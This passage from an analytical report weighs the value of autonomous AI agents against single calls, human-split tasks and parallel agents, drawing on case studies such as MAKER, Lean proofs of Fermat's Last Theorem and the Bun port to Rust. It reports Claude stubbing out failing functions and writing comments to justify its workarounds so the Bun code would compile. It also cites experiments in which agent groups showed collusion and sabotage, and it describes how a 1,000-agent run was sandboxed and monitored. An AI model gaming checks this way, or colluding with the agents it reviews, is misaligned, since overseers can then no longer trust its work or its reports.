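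These tasks are short in human time. ARC Prize reports that its human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes per game. The email fix takes the same time, yet here the choice of scaffold changed the score by 30 points or more. If length is measured in hours, this is evidence against the idea that design matters little on short tasks, although a game with hundreds of moves could count as long if length is measured in steps. Premise 4, that human time is a fair measure, therefore fails for these games.

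### The experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these experiments tests one model with and without an agent loop across a range of task lengths. Such an experiment could largely copy the design of *InteractiveWorld* (2026), which gave eight models 120 tasks from six families. It measured a task's length by the number of actions in a reference solution, not the number the model took. From the shortest to the longest tasks within a family, the success rate fell by 43 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 29 to 58. The analysis grouped the eight results for each task so that one unusually hard task didn't count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

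Researchers could repeat this with four designs for each model. The first would answer in a single call. The second would make many such calls, up to the agent's token budget, and use a program to choose an answer that passes the tests. The third would follow a fixed pipeline, and the fourth would be an autonomous agent. The second design is needed because an agent may read millions of tokens on a task, so some of its advantage could come from the extra computation rather than the freedom to choose its steps.

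Every design would need access to the same information. If the single call can't see the files that the agent can open, it will fail at every task length, and the experiment will measure access to files. On the longest tasks, a person might have to divide the work into parts. Those results should be reported separately because the person's planning would contribute to the score.

The tasks could be nested, as in Zhao's proposal for measuring hazard, by adding small parts of the time-zone project as short versions. Recording both human time and steps would show which predicts the agent's advantage. Neither design's success rate should be close to 0% or 100% at the chosen lengths, because the result would then depend largely on the choice of curve.

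Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose both designs succeed on 75% of short tasks, while on long tasks the single call succeeds 10% of the time and the agent 31%. The agent's odds of success then equal the single call's on short tasks and are four times as high on long ones, which is a big interaction between design and task length. With one run per design on each task, and treating the runs as independent, researchers would need about 108 tasks at each length for an 80% chance of detecting this interaction at the usual 5% significance level. METR's revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and with 31 tasks at each length the chance would be about one in three. Giving both designs the same tasks should improve these chances somewhat, because differences in task difficulty partly cancel out.

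Existing results could provide an easier first look. *Mingbird* (2026), a study of scaffolds for small models, cites a preregistered comparison by Starace that tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. The choice of scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points. GAIA has three levels of questions, based largely on how many steps and tools they require, so breaking down the scores by level might show whether the largest differences came from questions that take more steps.

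## Whether people can split long tasks into short AI calls

Even if an agent does far better than a single call on an eight-hour task, a person can make many calls. The booking-site developer could split the time-zone project into forty pieces, give each to a model in a separate call, and combine the answers herself. Premise 3 is that on long tasks this can't match what an autonomous agent achieves. Whether that is true depends heavily on the task, because some long tasks can be split into short ones with almost no extra work.

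### What splitting requires and what it costs

To split a task well, the developer must be able to specify the parts before the work starts. Otherwise she has to plan again after every answer. She must also be able to check each part by itself, or she will find errors only when she puts the parts together. Little information should have to pass between the parts, because she has to supply whatever information each call needs.

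*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to get more out of a model by splitting up its work, similarly concludes that splits designed entirely by people suit tasks with a known process. With these splits, the model doesn't have to plan and its results vary less, but the splits can't adapt to an unusual case.

Splitting a task takes human time because someone has to plan the parts, specify them, carry context from one to the next, and check and assemble the results. Two eight-hour jobs on the booking website show how much this time can vary.

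One job is to convert 240 email and page templates to a new format, which takes two minutes each by hand. The developer writes one instruction for all of them, and a short script sends each file to the model in its own call. A program then checks whether each new template displays the same text as the old one. Twelve fail, and she converts those by hand.

The other job is to repair a nightly import of bookings that keeps crashing. It has eight faults that would each take her an hour to fix, and the import only reaches each fault once she has fixed the one before. For every fault she spends five minutes working out what to ask, five describing the problem and five testing the answer. She also spends two minutes explaining each earlier fix, since any of them could have caused the new crash.

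| Human time spent on | 240 templates | Eight linked faults |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the parts | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Specifying them | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Carrying context | none | 56 minutes |
| Checking and assembling | 34 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Total | 64 minutes | 176 minutes |

If both jobs were twice as long, the templates would take 88 minutes of her time and the import 480. The time she spends carrying context grows with the square of the number of faults.

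On the template job, an agent would save her only the few minutes of planning, because it would need the same instruction and the same check as the split version. On the import, she would spend about 55 minutes, five on the request and 50 on the review at the rate assumed earlier. That saves two hours if the agent succeeds.

But on Claude Opus 4.6's fitted curve, the agent fails on 44% of eight-hour tasks. If she redoes every failed job by hand, her average rises to 266 minutes. A one-hour fix fails 19% of the time on the same curve, and redoing the failed fixes brings the split version to 265 minutes. If both of the model's horizons doubled, the agent would take 219 minutes of her time and the split version 239. These figures understate the time for the split version, because the curve comes from agents rather than single calls. They may also overstate the time for the agent, because a failed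 run may still leave several faults fixed. On these assumptions, splitting can compete even on a badly suited task while agents are unreliable, but it becomes less competitive as they improve.

### People who each saw one piece

The idea that small, isolated pieces of thinking can add up to a solution is older than today's AI agents. The research organisation Ought studied it under the name factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The motive was partly safety, because if people can understand the pieces, they can supervise the reasoning itself instead of judging only the final result.

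In July 2018, Ought (2018) planned to measure how much harder a problem gets when each person sees only one piece of it. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a relay experiment that followed that autumn. Programmers worked on math puzzles that required a short program. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem.

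The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. For these players, the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, though the time was unevenly spread and 15 problems had at most five players. Goldhaber and Evans also caution that the players were new to the format and that nobody ran a matched test of people working alone.

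The failures came largely from missing context. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug survived to the end because nobody could both understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Players made progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which they could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

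Ought's next experiments gave people the easier role of judging an argument instead of producing one. In Ought (2020), an expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and never saw the review. A claim passed only if every step looked sound.

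With the best settings, the judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Without evidence, they had done no better than chance. But Ought chose the best settings after seeing the results, and with other reasonable settings, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. Remarks scattered through the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no 200-character quotation could convey that. Someone who had read the whole review, perhaps 5,000 characters long, would have seen the mistake at once. These experiments tested people, not language models, which can read a long document in seconds. But missing context would still be a problem for a model if the person making the calls left out an important remark.

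### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which almost no context has to pass between steps. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually managed five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

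The MAKER system makes a separate set of calls for every move. Each call contains the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if it did not move last time, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns its move and the new position, which go into the next set of calls.

A program discards answers that are badly formatted or too long, because these are more often wrong. It keeps calling the AI until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then goes on to the next move.

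The voting rule is what keeps the error low. Let *p* be the chance that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote is for the same wrong answer. In any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, it gets *k* more votes than the wrong one. Swapping right and wrong votes turns this into a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and makes it less likely by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*. Every winning sequence has a losing twin of this kind, so the right answer wins with probability

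1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The chance of getting all the moves right is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of 1,048,575. Each move takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes, where *p* is the chance that a single vote is right. The table assumes that *p* is 99%.

| Lead required | Votes per move | Error rate per move | Chance of no errors in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0% |
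| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote takes about one more call per move and cuts the error rate 99-fold. A puzzle 99 times as long would therefore need a lead only one vote larger to stay as reliable. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

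Voting is this cheap only when each call handles a small part of the task. If each call had to produce 100 moves, a model that is 99% accurate on each move would get all 100 right 37% of the time, and the whole puzzle would cost 2.7 times as much by Meyerson and colleagues' formula. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost about 23,000 times as much, because almost no answer would be entirely correct.

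The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model that got most moves right more than 99% of the time, and required a lead of three. MAKER solved the entire million-step puzzle without an error. It is close to what this report calls a single-call design, because an ordinary program decided what happened after each call and no agent chose its own path.

That success depends on errors being independent across votes. In a preliminary test, the model tried the same 10,000 moves twice and never got a move wrong both times. But move 10,241 of the full run took 18 votes. In sample wrong answers, the model misread the disks on one peg, taking the bottom disk for the top one, and proposed the same illegal move. Had that mistake been more common than the right answer, extra votes would have made a wrong move more likely, and a single wrong move would have ruined the run. If only 40% of votes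 are right, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it 2%.

Splitting the puzzle also required knowing the strategy beforehand, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied it in every prompt. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle without a model, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out clear instructions, separately from whether they can plan. For the faulty import, nobody can write a rule that always gives the next step. Votes are also harder to count, because MAKER counted two answers as agreeing only if they were identical, and two correct repairs to a program rarely are.

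### What a supplied plan adds

Most tests of human-supplied plans give the plan to an agent, so they show how much it helps but not whether single calls can replace the agent. In an early example, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gave eight models 40 hacking challenges. The models attempted each challenge both whole and with a series of questions leading up to the answer.

Across the eight models, the average success rate rose from 9.7% to 10.9%, a gain of about half a challenge out of 40. GPT-4o went from 12.5% to 17.5% and Llama 3.1 405B from 7.5% to 15%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%. Without the questions, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with them GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes. In later runs with three attempts and a better terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken over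 two hours.

Even these gains may overstate the benefit of splitting. Agents had 15 steps for a whole challenge but five per question when it was split, so five questions allowed 25 steps. The questions also contained hints. In one challenge, GPT-4o couldn't name the file with the security flaw, but the next question named it. On the hardest challenge, no model succeeded even after being told which kind of attack to use. Those models are now very old, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) scores agents on whole Cybench challenges.

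Human plans helped much more in LongCLI-Bench, where they more than tripled Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows*, clearer instructions that named the exact files and formats doubled the number of tasks an agent fully solved, but only from two to four out of twelve, and several tasks showed no improvement.

Some developers who work with agents split tasks. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed some developers who handed over a whole software issue and others who assigned one part at a time. Those who split the work could catch mistakes earlier, but they had to do more planning and explaining. Some started with the whole issue and switched to smaller parts when the result was incomplete. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) looked for parts that they could test separately and that had few side effects.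 They also found it hard to tell in advance when guiding the agent would take more effort than it saved.

The most favourable evidence for human direction comes from ordinary use. Anthropic estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours when customers' software calls the model, and of about 19 hours in Claude's chat service. The equivalent figure on METR's benchmark is roughly two hours. Anthropic's suggested explanation is that users break complex tasks into steps and help the model correct its course.

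That probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If it did, human direction would be worth far more than autonomy on tasks of several hours. But users choose what to bring to a chat and may avoid tasks they expect to fail. Also, according to the full report by Anthropic (2026), Claude estimated both the success rates and the hours the work would have taken a person from the transcripts.

### Parallel and sequential work

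The contrast between the templates and the import also appears when several agents share a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In one kind, the agents never communicated. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and combined the results. In the other two, agents could talk to each other, either with or without a coordinator. All had the same tools, prompts and limit on total rounds of work.

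| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting in a game | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In the crafting game, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see, so only one agent had necessary work.

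Kim and colleagues rated these two benchmarks almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the best team gained 81% on one and lost 39% on the other. They attribute the difference to whether later steps depend on earlier ones. This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the autonomy hypothesis, because a task's length is a poor guide to whether its steps depend on each other, and a thousand-hour task could be as easy to split as the templates.

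The study also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This complicates the comparison between the crafting and financial benchmarks, because the single agent scored above that level on the first and below it on the second. But a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will do better. On a set of command-line tasks, the single agent scored 34.4% and a coordinated team scored 27.8%.

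Teams whose agents worked separately had an "error amplification" of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Models have improved since, and newer evidence suggests that splitting tasks now adds less. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested agents that build whole programs, alone or with helpers called subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, the helpers produced a small gain at several times the cost, and the gain was larger on hard tasks. Some of the gain came from better checking. Adding one sentence that told a single agent to test the program it was supposed to imitate brought its score closer to the score with helpers. The newest models check more and organise their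 code better on their own.

### Who writes the plan

In many of these systems, a model splits the task. *CodeDelegator* (2026) describes one in which a planning model divides a task, writes a specification for each part and starts a fresh agent to carry it out. If a part fails, the planner improves the specification or changes the plan. A person using such a system avoids most of the drawbacks in the table above, but no longer decides how to divide the task.

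The rules for splitting a task well are much the same for a model as for a person. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces delegation instructions that tell the model to hand over concrete, self-contained tasks, to keep two helpers from editing the same files, and to do a task itself if it can't take its next step until that task is done.

Models don't necessarily find more independent parts in harder tasks. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), coding agents created an average of 6.7 helpers on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones. But one benchmark accounted for 15% of the hard tasks and 63% of the helpers used on them. Assuming every task had the same number of runs, the other hard tasks averaged about 6.9 helpers, almost the same as the easy ones.

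People and models can also share the planning. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used a fixed workflow of five stages, and within each stage a main agent divided the work among fresh subagents. The person who designed the workflow set the order of the stages, and the agent could adapt its plan within each stage to what it found. For the time-zone project, the developer might require the database conversion to come before the calendar and let the agent plan the rest.

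*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes levels at which agents take over first executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking down goals, and finally interpreting those goals. The person still owns the goal at every level. So a system that consists entirely of short calls can still be autonomous if a model chooses the calls and nobody approves them. In MAKER, by contrast, people settled the method before the system made the first of its more than a million calls.

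Approving the model's plan lets the developer direct some of the work again, but only the part the plan covers. For the templates, one approval covers all 240 files. For the import, the plan can describe only the first fault, so the developer would have to approve seven revisions to have a say in the rest.

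## Many agents in parallel and the limit of human attention

While one agent works unattended on the nightly report, the developer can start a second on the invoices and a third on the help pages. The important measure is then how much finished work she gets from a day. With a single agent, an approval mostly delays that agent, but with several, she can't attend to the others while she handles one, so her attention limits the total.

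### How many agents one person can run

Researchers worked out this limit for robots about twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. The other quantity is interaction effort, roughly the time the operator needs to get it going again. The number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out, is

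(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of the developer's attention to review the result and give the next instruction. Each cycle takes 35 minutes and uses a seventh of her time, so she can run seven agents before they start waiting for her. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance in the same way to find the largest team an operator can manage. They also used it to predict a team's performance when its robots are sufficiently independent, which seven agents editing the same booking code would not be.

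The formula changes the comparison between gated and unattended work. The table assumes 30-second steps and one-minute approvals, as before.

| Design | Steps per hour, one agent | Agents one person can run | Steps per hour, as many agents as she can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at every step | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Five-minute review after 30 minutes | 103 | 7 | 720 |

The unattended design completes 2.6 times as many steps when the developer runs one agent, and 12 times as many when they run all the agents they can handle. The second figure assumes that a five-minute review is an acceptable substitute for 60 approvals. For someone with plenty of work to hand over, the autonomy premium is therefore much larger than the delay to a single task suggests.

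This advantage depends on how much work the developer gets for each minute of attention, not on the length of the runs. If each agent works for three minutes and then needs 30 seconds of review, the developer can also run seven agents and get 720 steps an hour.

The number of agents is also a poor measure of output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. Conversely, if the developer's agents did their 30 minutes of work in 15, she could run only four of them but would still review 12 pieces of work an hour.

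### Queues and switching

Seven agents keep the developer exactly busy only if they finish in turn. Real agents sometimes finish together and sometimes leave her with nothing to review. Suppose that run times and review times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution that queueing theory often uses. With *N* agents, the share of time she is busy is 1 − 1/*S*(*N*), where *S*(0) = 1 and

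*S*(*N*) = 1 + (*N*/6) × *S*(*N* − 1)

The 6 is the average run time divided by the average review time.

| Agents | Developer busy | Reviews per hour | Average wait for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1.7 | none |
| 3 | 41% | 4.9 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 64% | 7.7 | 4 minutes |
| 7 | 81% | 9.8 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 96% | 11.5 | 17 minutes |
| 14 | almost 100% | 12.0 | 35 minutes |

Seven agents now deliver 81% of what the simple formula predicts. Doubling the number of agents to 14 adds only 22% to her output, and each finished piece of work waits more than four times as long.

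These agents stop while they wait, which keeps the queue short. The queue can grow longer when agents start new work after submitting a pull request. If their requests arrive at random and take up a share *u* of a reviewer's time, the average wait with five-minute reviews is 5*u*/(1 − *u*) minutes. The wait is five minutes at 50%, 45 minutes at 90% and 95 minutes at 95%. Above 100%, the backlog grows for as long as the agents keep working.

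Switching between agents takes time too, because the developer has to recall what each one was doing. One minute of recall per review lowers the limit from seven agents to six. Ten minutes, the low end of the recovery time reported for an interrupted bug fix, lowers it to three.

Longer runs do have an advantage here, because the time lost at each switch is fixed and matters more when there is less work between switches. With three-minute runs and 30-second reviews, adding a minute of recall to each switch cuts the limit from seven agents to three. Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has to keep each one's state in working memory. Adding a seventh agent would therefore probably make the other six harder to supervise.

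### Longer runs and longer reviews

If agents can work alone for twice as long, the effect on the developer's output depends on how long she takes to review the result. The table starts from 30-minute runs and five-minute reviews. In the middle column, half of the review time is fixed and half grows with the length of the run.

| Unattended run | Agents, review time fixed | Agents, half of it grows | Agents, all of it grows |
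|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 hours | 25 | 10.6 | 7 |
| 4 hours | 49 | 11.7 | 7 |

If review time stays fixed, doubling the length of a run nearly doubles the number of agents she can run. If review time doubles too, she can run no more agents than before and gets no more done. In the middle case, she can never run more than 13 agents, however long the runs become.

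The last column is closer to the review times assumed earlier, which were two minutes plus a tenth of the time a person would need for the task. An agent five times as fast as a person does 150 minutes of human work in half an hour, and reviewing that work would take 17 minutes. The developer could run 2.8 such agents at once. Doubling the run to an hour would raise that to 2.9, and she could never manage more than three, however long the run.

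Longer runs can also require longer instructions. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and can then reason alone for a long time. Writing the logic might take so much effort that the operator has less free time than before.

### What happens to review in practice

The evidence on which column is right is indirect. One hobbyist's experience resembles the first column. *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026) describes how Corwin went from spending an hour a night on a single feature of a video game to running agents around the clock on several computers. The agents now produce about eight pull requests a day, and Corwin still spends about an hour a night, now playing the game, which works out to seven or eight minutes per pull request. But playing a game mainly shows whether it runs and is fun. It reveals much less about the state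 of the code, which a business would also have to maintain.

Over time, the GitHub reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study took more than three times as long to get to agents' pull requests and wrote fewer comments. This pattern doesn't fit neatly into any column. If the reviewers were reading less carefully, review time could look fixed in the data only because they checked less of each piece.

The formula assumes that a developer's attention doesn't decline as she does more reviews, but it may. Anthropic's testers caught the fewest dangerous commands after 50 or more permission prompts. A developer doing 12 reviews an hour would reach her fiftieth in just over four hours, though her attention may last longer on finished work than on permission prompts.

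The best-known counts of agents running at once come from demonstrations. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Other projects at Anthropic have used 64 and 1,000 agents. These demonstrations show what expert staff at a company that sells agents can do on tasks chosen to suit the agents, but they provide little evidence of how many agents an ordinary developer runs.

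### Two proofs and a port

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can verify. The run took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal. Anthropic says one researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional high-level instructions, such as to finish a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon.

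At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 13 working years to read this proof. Nobody had to read it to know that it was right, because Lean checked every step. Two other programs then checked the result independently, and one of them confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that is in Mathlib, the mathematical community's library.

Peng did more than the instructions suggest. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. It keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller ones it depends on, so an agent can see which are ready to work on. Olsen and Goodrich count the engineering that makes a robot more autonomous as a demanding form of interaction. By that standard, much of the human effort fell outside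 the 11 days.

A later run used neither the platform nor the researcher. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. They had a head start, with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. At seven agents per person, such a team would need 143 supervisors. Instead, a program graded each submitted proof, and the lead agent received automatic reminders of how much time was left. Hardware had become the obstacle. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

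The company Axiom Math formalized a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Lean again checked every logical step. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors, four of them core, and publish the blueprint they gave the agents at the start.

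Most errors in the published proof were small, such as typos, but the project had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the literature, and Axiom consulted experts in the field about its list of errors. A list of contributors doesn't show how many hours anyone spent supervising, so the number of agents per person is unknown.

The third project moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works for its owner, Anthropic, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that up to 64 Claudes at a time ported 535,496 lines in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

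Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For every change, one Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, Sumner usually had Claude change the instructions for the whole process instead of repairing the code by hand. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes, so new instructions banned those commands.

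Sumner used Bun's existing tests to decide when the port was ready. They contain over a million separate checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. He merged the new version once every test passed on all platforms, after confirming that none had been skipped. Willison (2026) found that by July the new version was apparently running on millions of devices as part of Claude Code. Still, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port but broke after it. The developers say they have fixed them.

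### The backlog after the port

Bun also shows how work can pile up when agents keep producing it after the main job is done. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's AI account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. Spending five minutes on each additional request would take one person about five and a half hours a day, on top of the time spent on requests the team was already closing.

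In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen later found over 5,000 open requests from all contributors. In one month the AI account made about 15,800 commits (saved sets of changes), twenty times as many as Sumner. Spending one minute on each commit would take 263 hours, well over a full-time month. Piirainen also lists missed dates for the stable release, which had still not appeared after 17 August.

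Both writers are critics of the rewrite. Some of the open requests may be duplicates or failed attempts rather than work waiting for a person, and a stable release can slip for many reasons. But the pattern is what queueing theory predicts when agents don't stop to wait for their reviewer. The port only had to behave like the old program, and tests could largely determine whether it did, but they often can't determine whether Bun should accept a new feature or a particular repair.

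### Checks that need no attention

A proof checker removes the limit because the part a person must inspect doesn't grow with the work. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that part is the one-line statement of the theorem, whether the proof has a thousand lines or 13 million. The intermediate statements don't need human review. If an agent words one badly, Lean still rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the mistake wastes effort but can't make the final proof invalid.

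Failed work also goes straight back to the agents. Suppose a checker settles 98% of the 30-minute runs and sends the other 2% to the developer, who spends five minutes on each. Her average attention per run falls to six seconds, and the formula gives 301 agents instead of seven. If the checker can settle only 90% of runs, the formula gives 61.

FormaTheoria, a Chinese project working on the same classification as Axiom, combines automation with gates of this kind. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the system pauses when it finds something doubtful and refers it to a person. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast. Changes that could affect the whole project still had to be made one at a time, which limits the gain from adding agents even when no work is waiting for review.

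Someone still has to make sure the checker tests the right thing. That was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement is short and already in the library. The classification theorem lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and if any of them is defined incorrectly, a valid proof could establish a different theorem.

Software tests are weaker because they cover only the cases their writers thought of. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raised this objection to the Bun port. He asked why the tests had missed the bugs in the Zig version if they were good enough to verify a million lines that no person reviewed. 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, includes his question.

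This is a good objection to relying on tests alone, because a suite that the old program passed despite its bugs can't show that the new one is free of them. Sumner replies partly that Rust adds a second check, since its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler enforces fewer of its rules. The 19 regressions suggest that the tests were good enough to make the port feasible, but not to catch everything a careful reader might have caught.

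Few firms have a million checks ready before they start. The booking website's developer would have to write tests for the time-zone project, or have an agent write them and then review them. Reviewing the tests also takes attention, though she can reuse them on every later run.

### AI reviewers

Where no exact checker exists, a second model can review the work. It is cheap to run and doesn't get tired. Sumner used two reviewers for every change in Bun. They worked in separate sessions from the model that wrote the code and were told to look only for faults. In the first Fermat run, agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on a proof began, and they caught several false statements early.

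A second AI reviewer, like a second human reviewer, helps only if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, two reviewers together miss 4%, and ten miss about one in ten million. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that every copy of the model shares, and the rest are unrelated. Two reviewers then miss 11%, and ten still miss 10%. Adding copies soon stops helping, but a test, a different model or a person might catch the errors that every copy misses.

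Shared faults of this sort occurred during the Bun port. To get the code to compile, Claude replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins, and it began to write long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The reviewers had presumably been approving at least some of these changes.

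Sumner could supervise 64 agents alone by looking for patterns in their mistakes, because a single new rule corrected all the agents at once. This kind of supervision takes time for each new type of mistake rather than for each run, so one person could keep up with more agents as long as they keep making the same few mistakes. It works less well for rare errors, which a person sampling the output will probably never see.

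Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to unwanted results in a group. Its experiments on groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Reviewers that collude with the agents they review would be worse than reviewers with a blind spot, because the errors they let through would be deliberate.

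Checking the product also doesn't show how the agents behaved. Lean can confirm a proof, but it can't detect whether an agent tried to break into another system while writing it. In the 1,000-agent run, Martin and colleagues therefore kept every agent in a sandbox without internet access. One program screened each command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the team's actions offline. A person who approved the same actions at eight seconds each, the fastest rate in the experiments on approval prompts, could keep up with fewer than five agents if each agent took 30 seconds per step.

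## Cases where task length does not explain the value of autonomy

The booking website must check whether each card used for payment is stolen. A person could judge a payment in about 20 seconds, but if the developer had to approve every decision, customers would leave. Autonomy is therefore very valuable on this very short task. A lawsuit is a very long task, yet a lawyer who approves every filing may barely delay it. Other variables explain both cases better than length does.

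### Decisions that cannot wait

An approval can destroy the value of a decision that has a deadline. Suppose approvals take a minute on average and vary randomly, following the same exponential distribution as the review times earlier. If a result is useless after a deadline *D*, and the average wait is *w*, the chance of getting approval in time is

1 − e^(−*D*/*w*)

If the payment page times out after two seconds, that chance is 3%. With a ten-minute deadline, it is almost 100%, though the decision takes just as long.

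Driving has even shorter deadlines. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so a driver who took a second and a half to approve braking would add 21 metres to the stopping distance. People who supervise driving software instead watch the road and take over when necessary.

Outages are slower, but they can happen when nobody is awake. If the booking site crashes at 3 am and a restart takes five minutes, an agent that needs approval will leave the site down until the developer looks at her phone, perhaps at 9 am. She could avoid this by permitting restarts in advance.

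Cases like these favour removing the approval, but not necessarily using an agent. A fraud filter can use a single-call design, in which one call produces a score and ordinary software then accepts or refuses the payment. The autonomy premium here is large compared with a gated design and zero compared with a single call, so whether a claim about the premium on short tasks is true can depend on which design is used for comparison.

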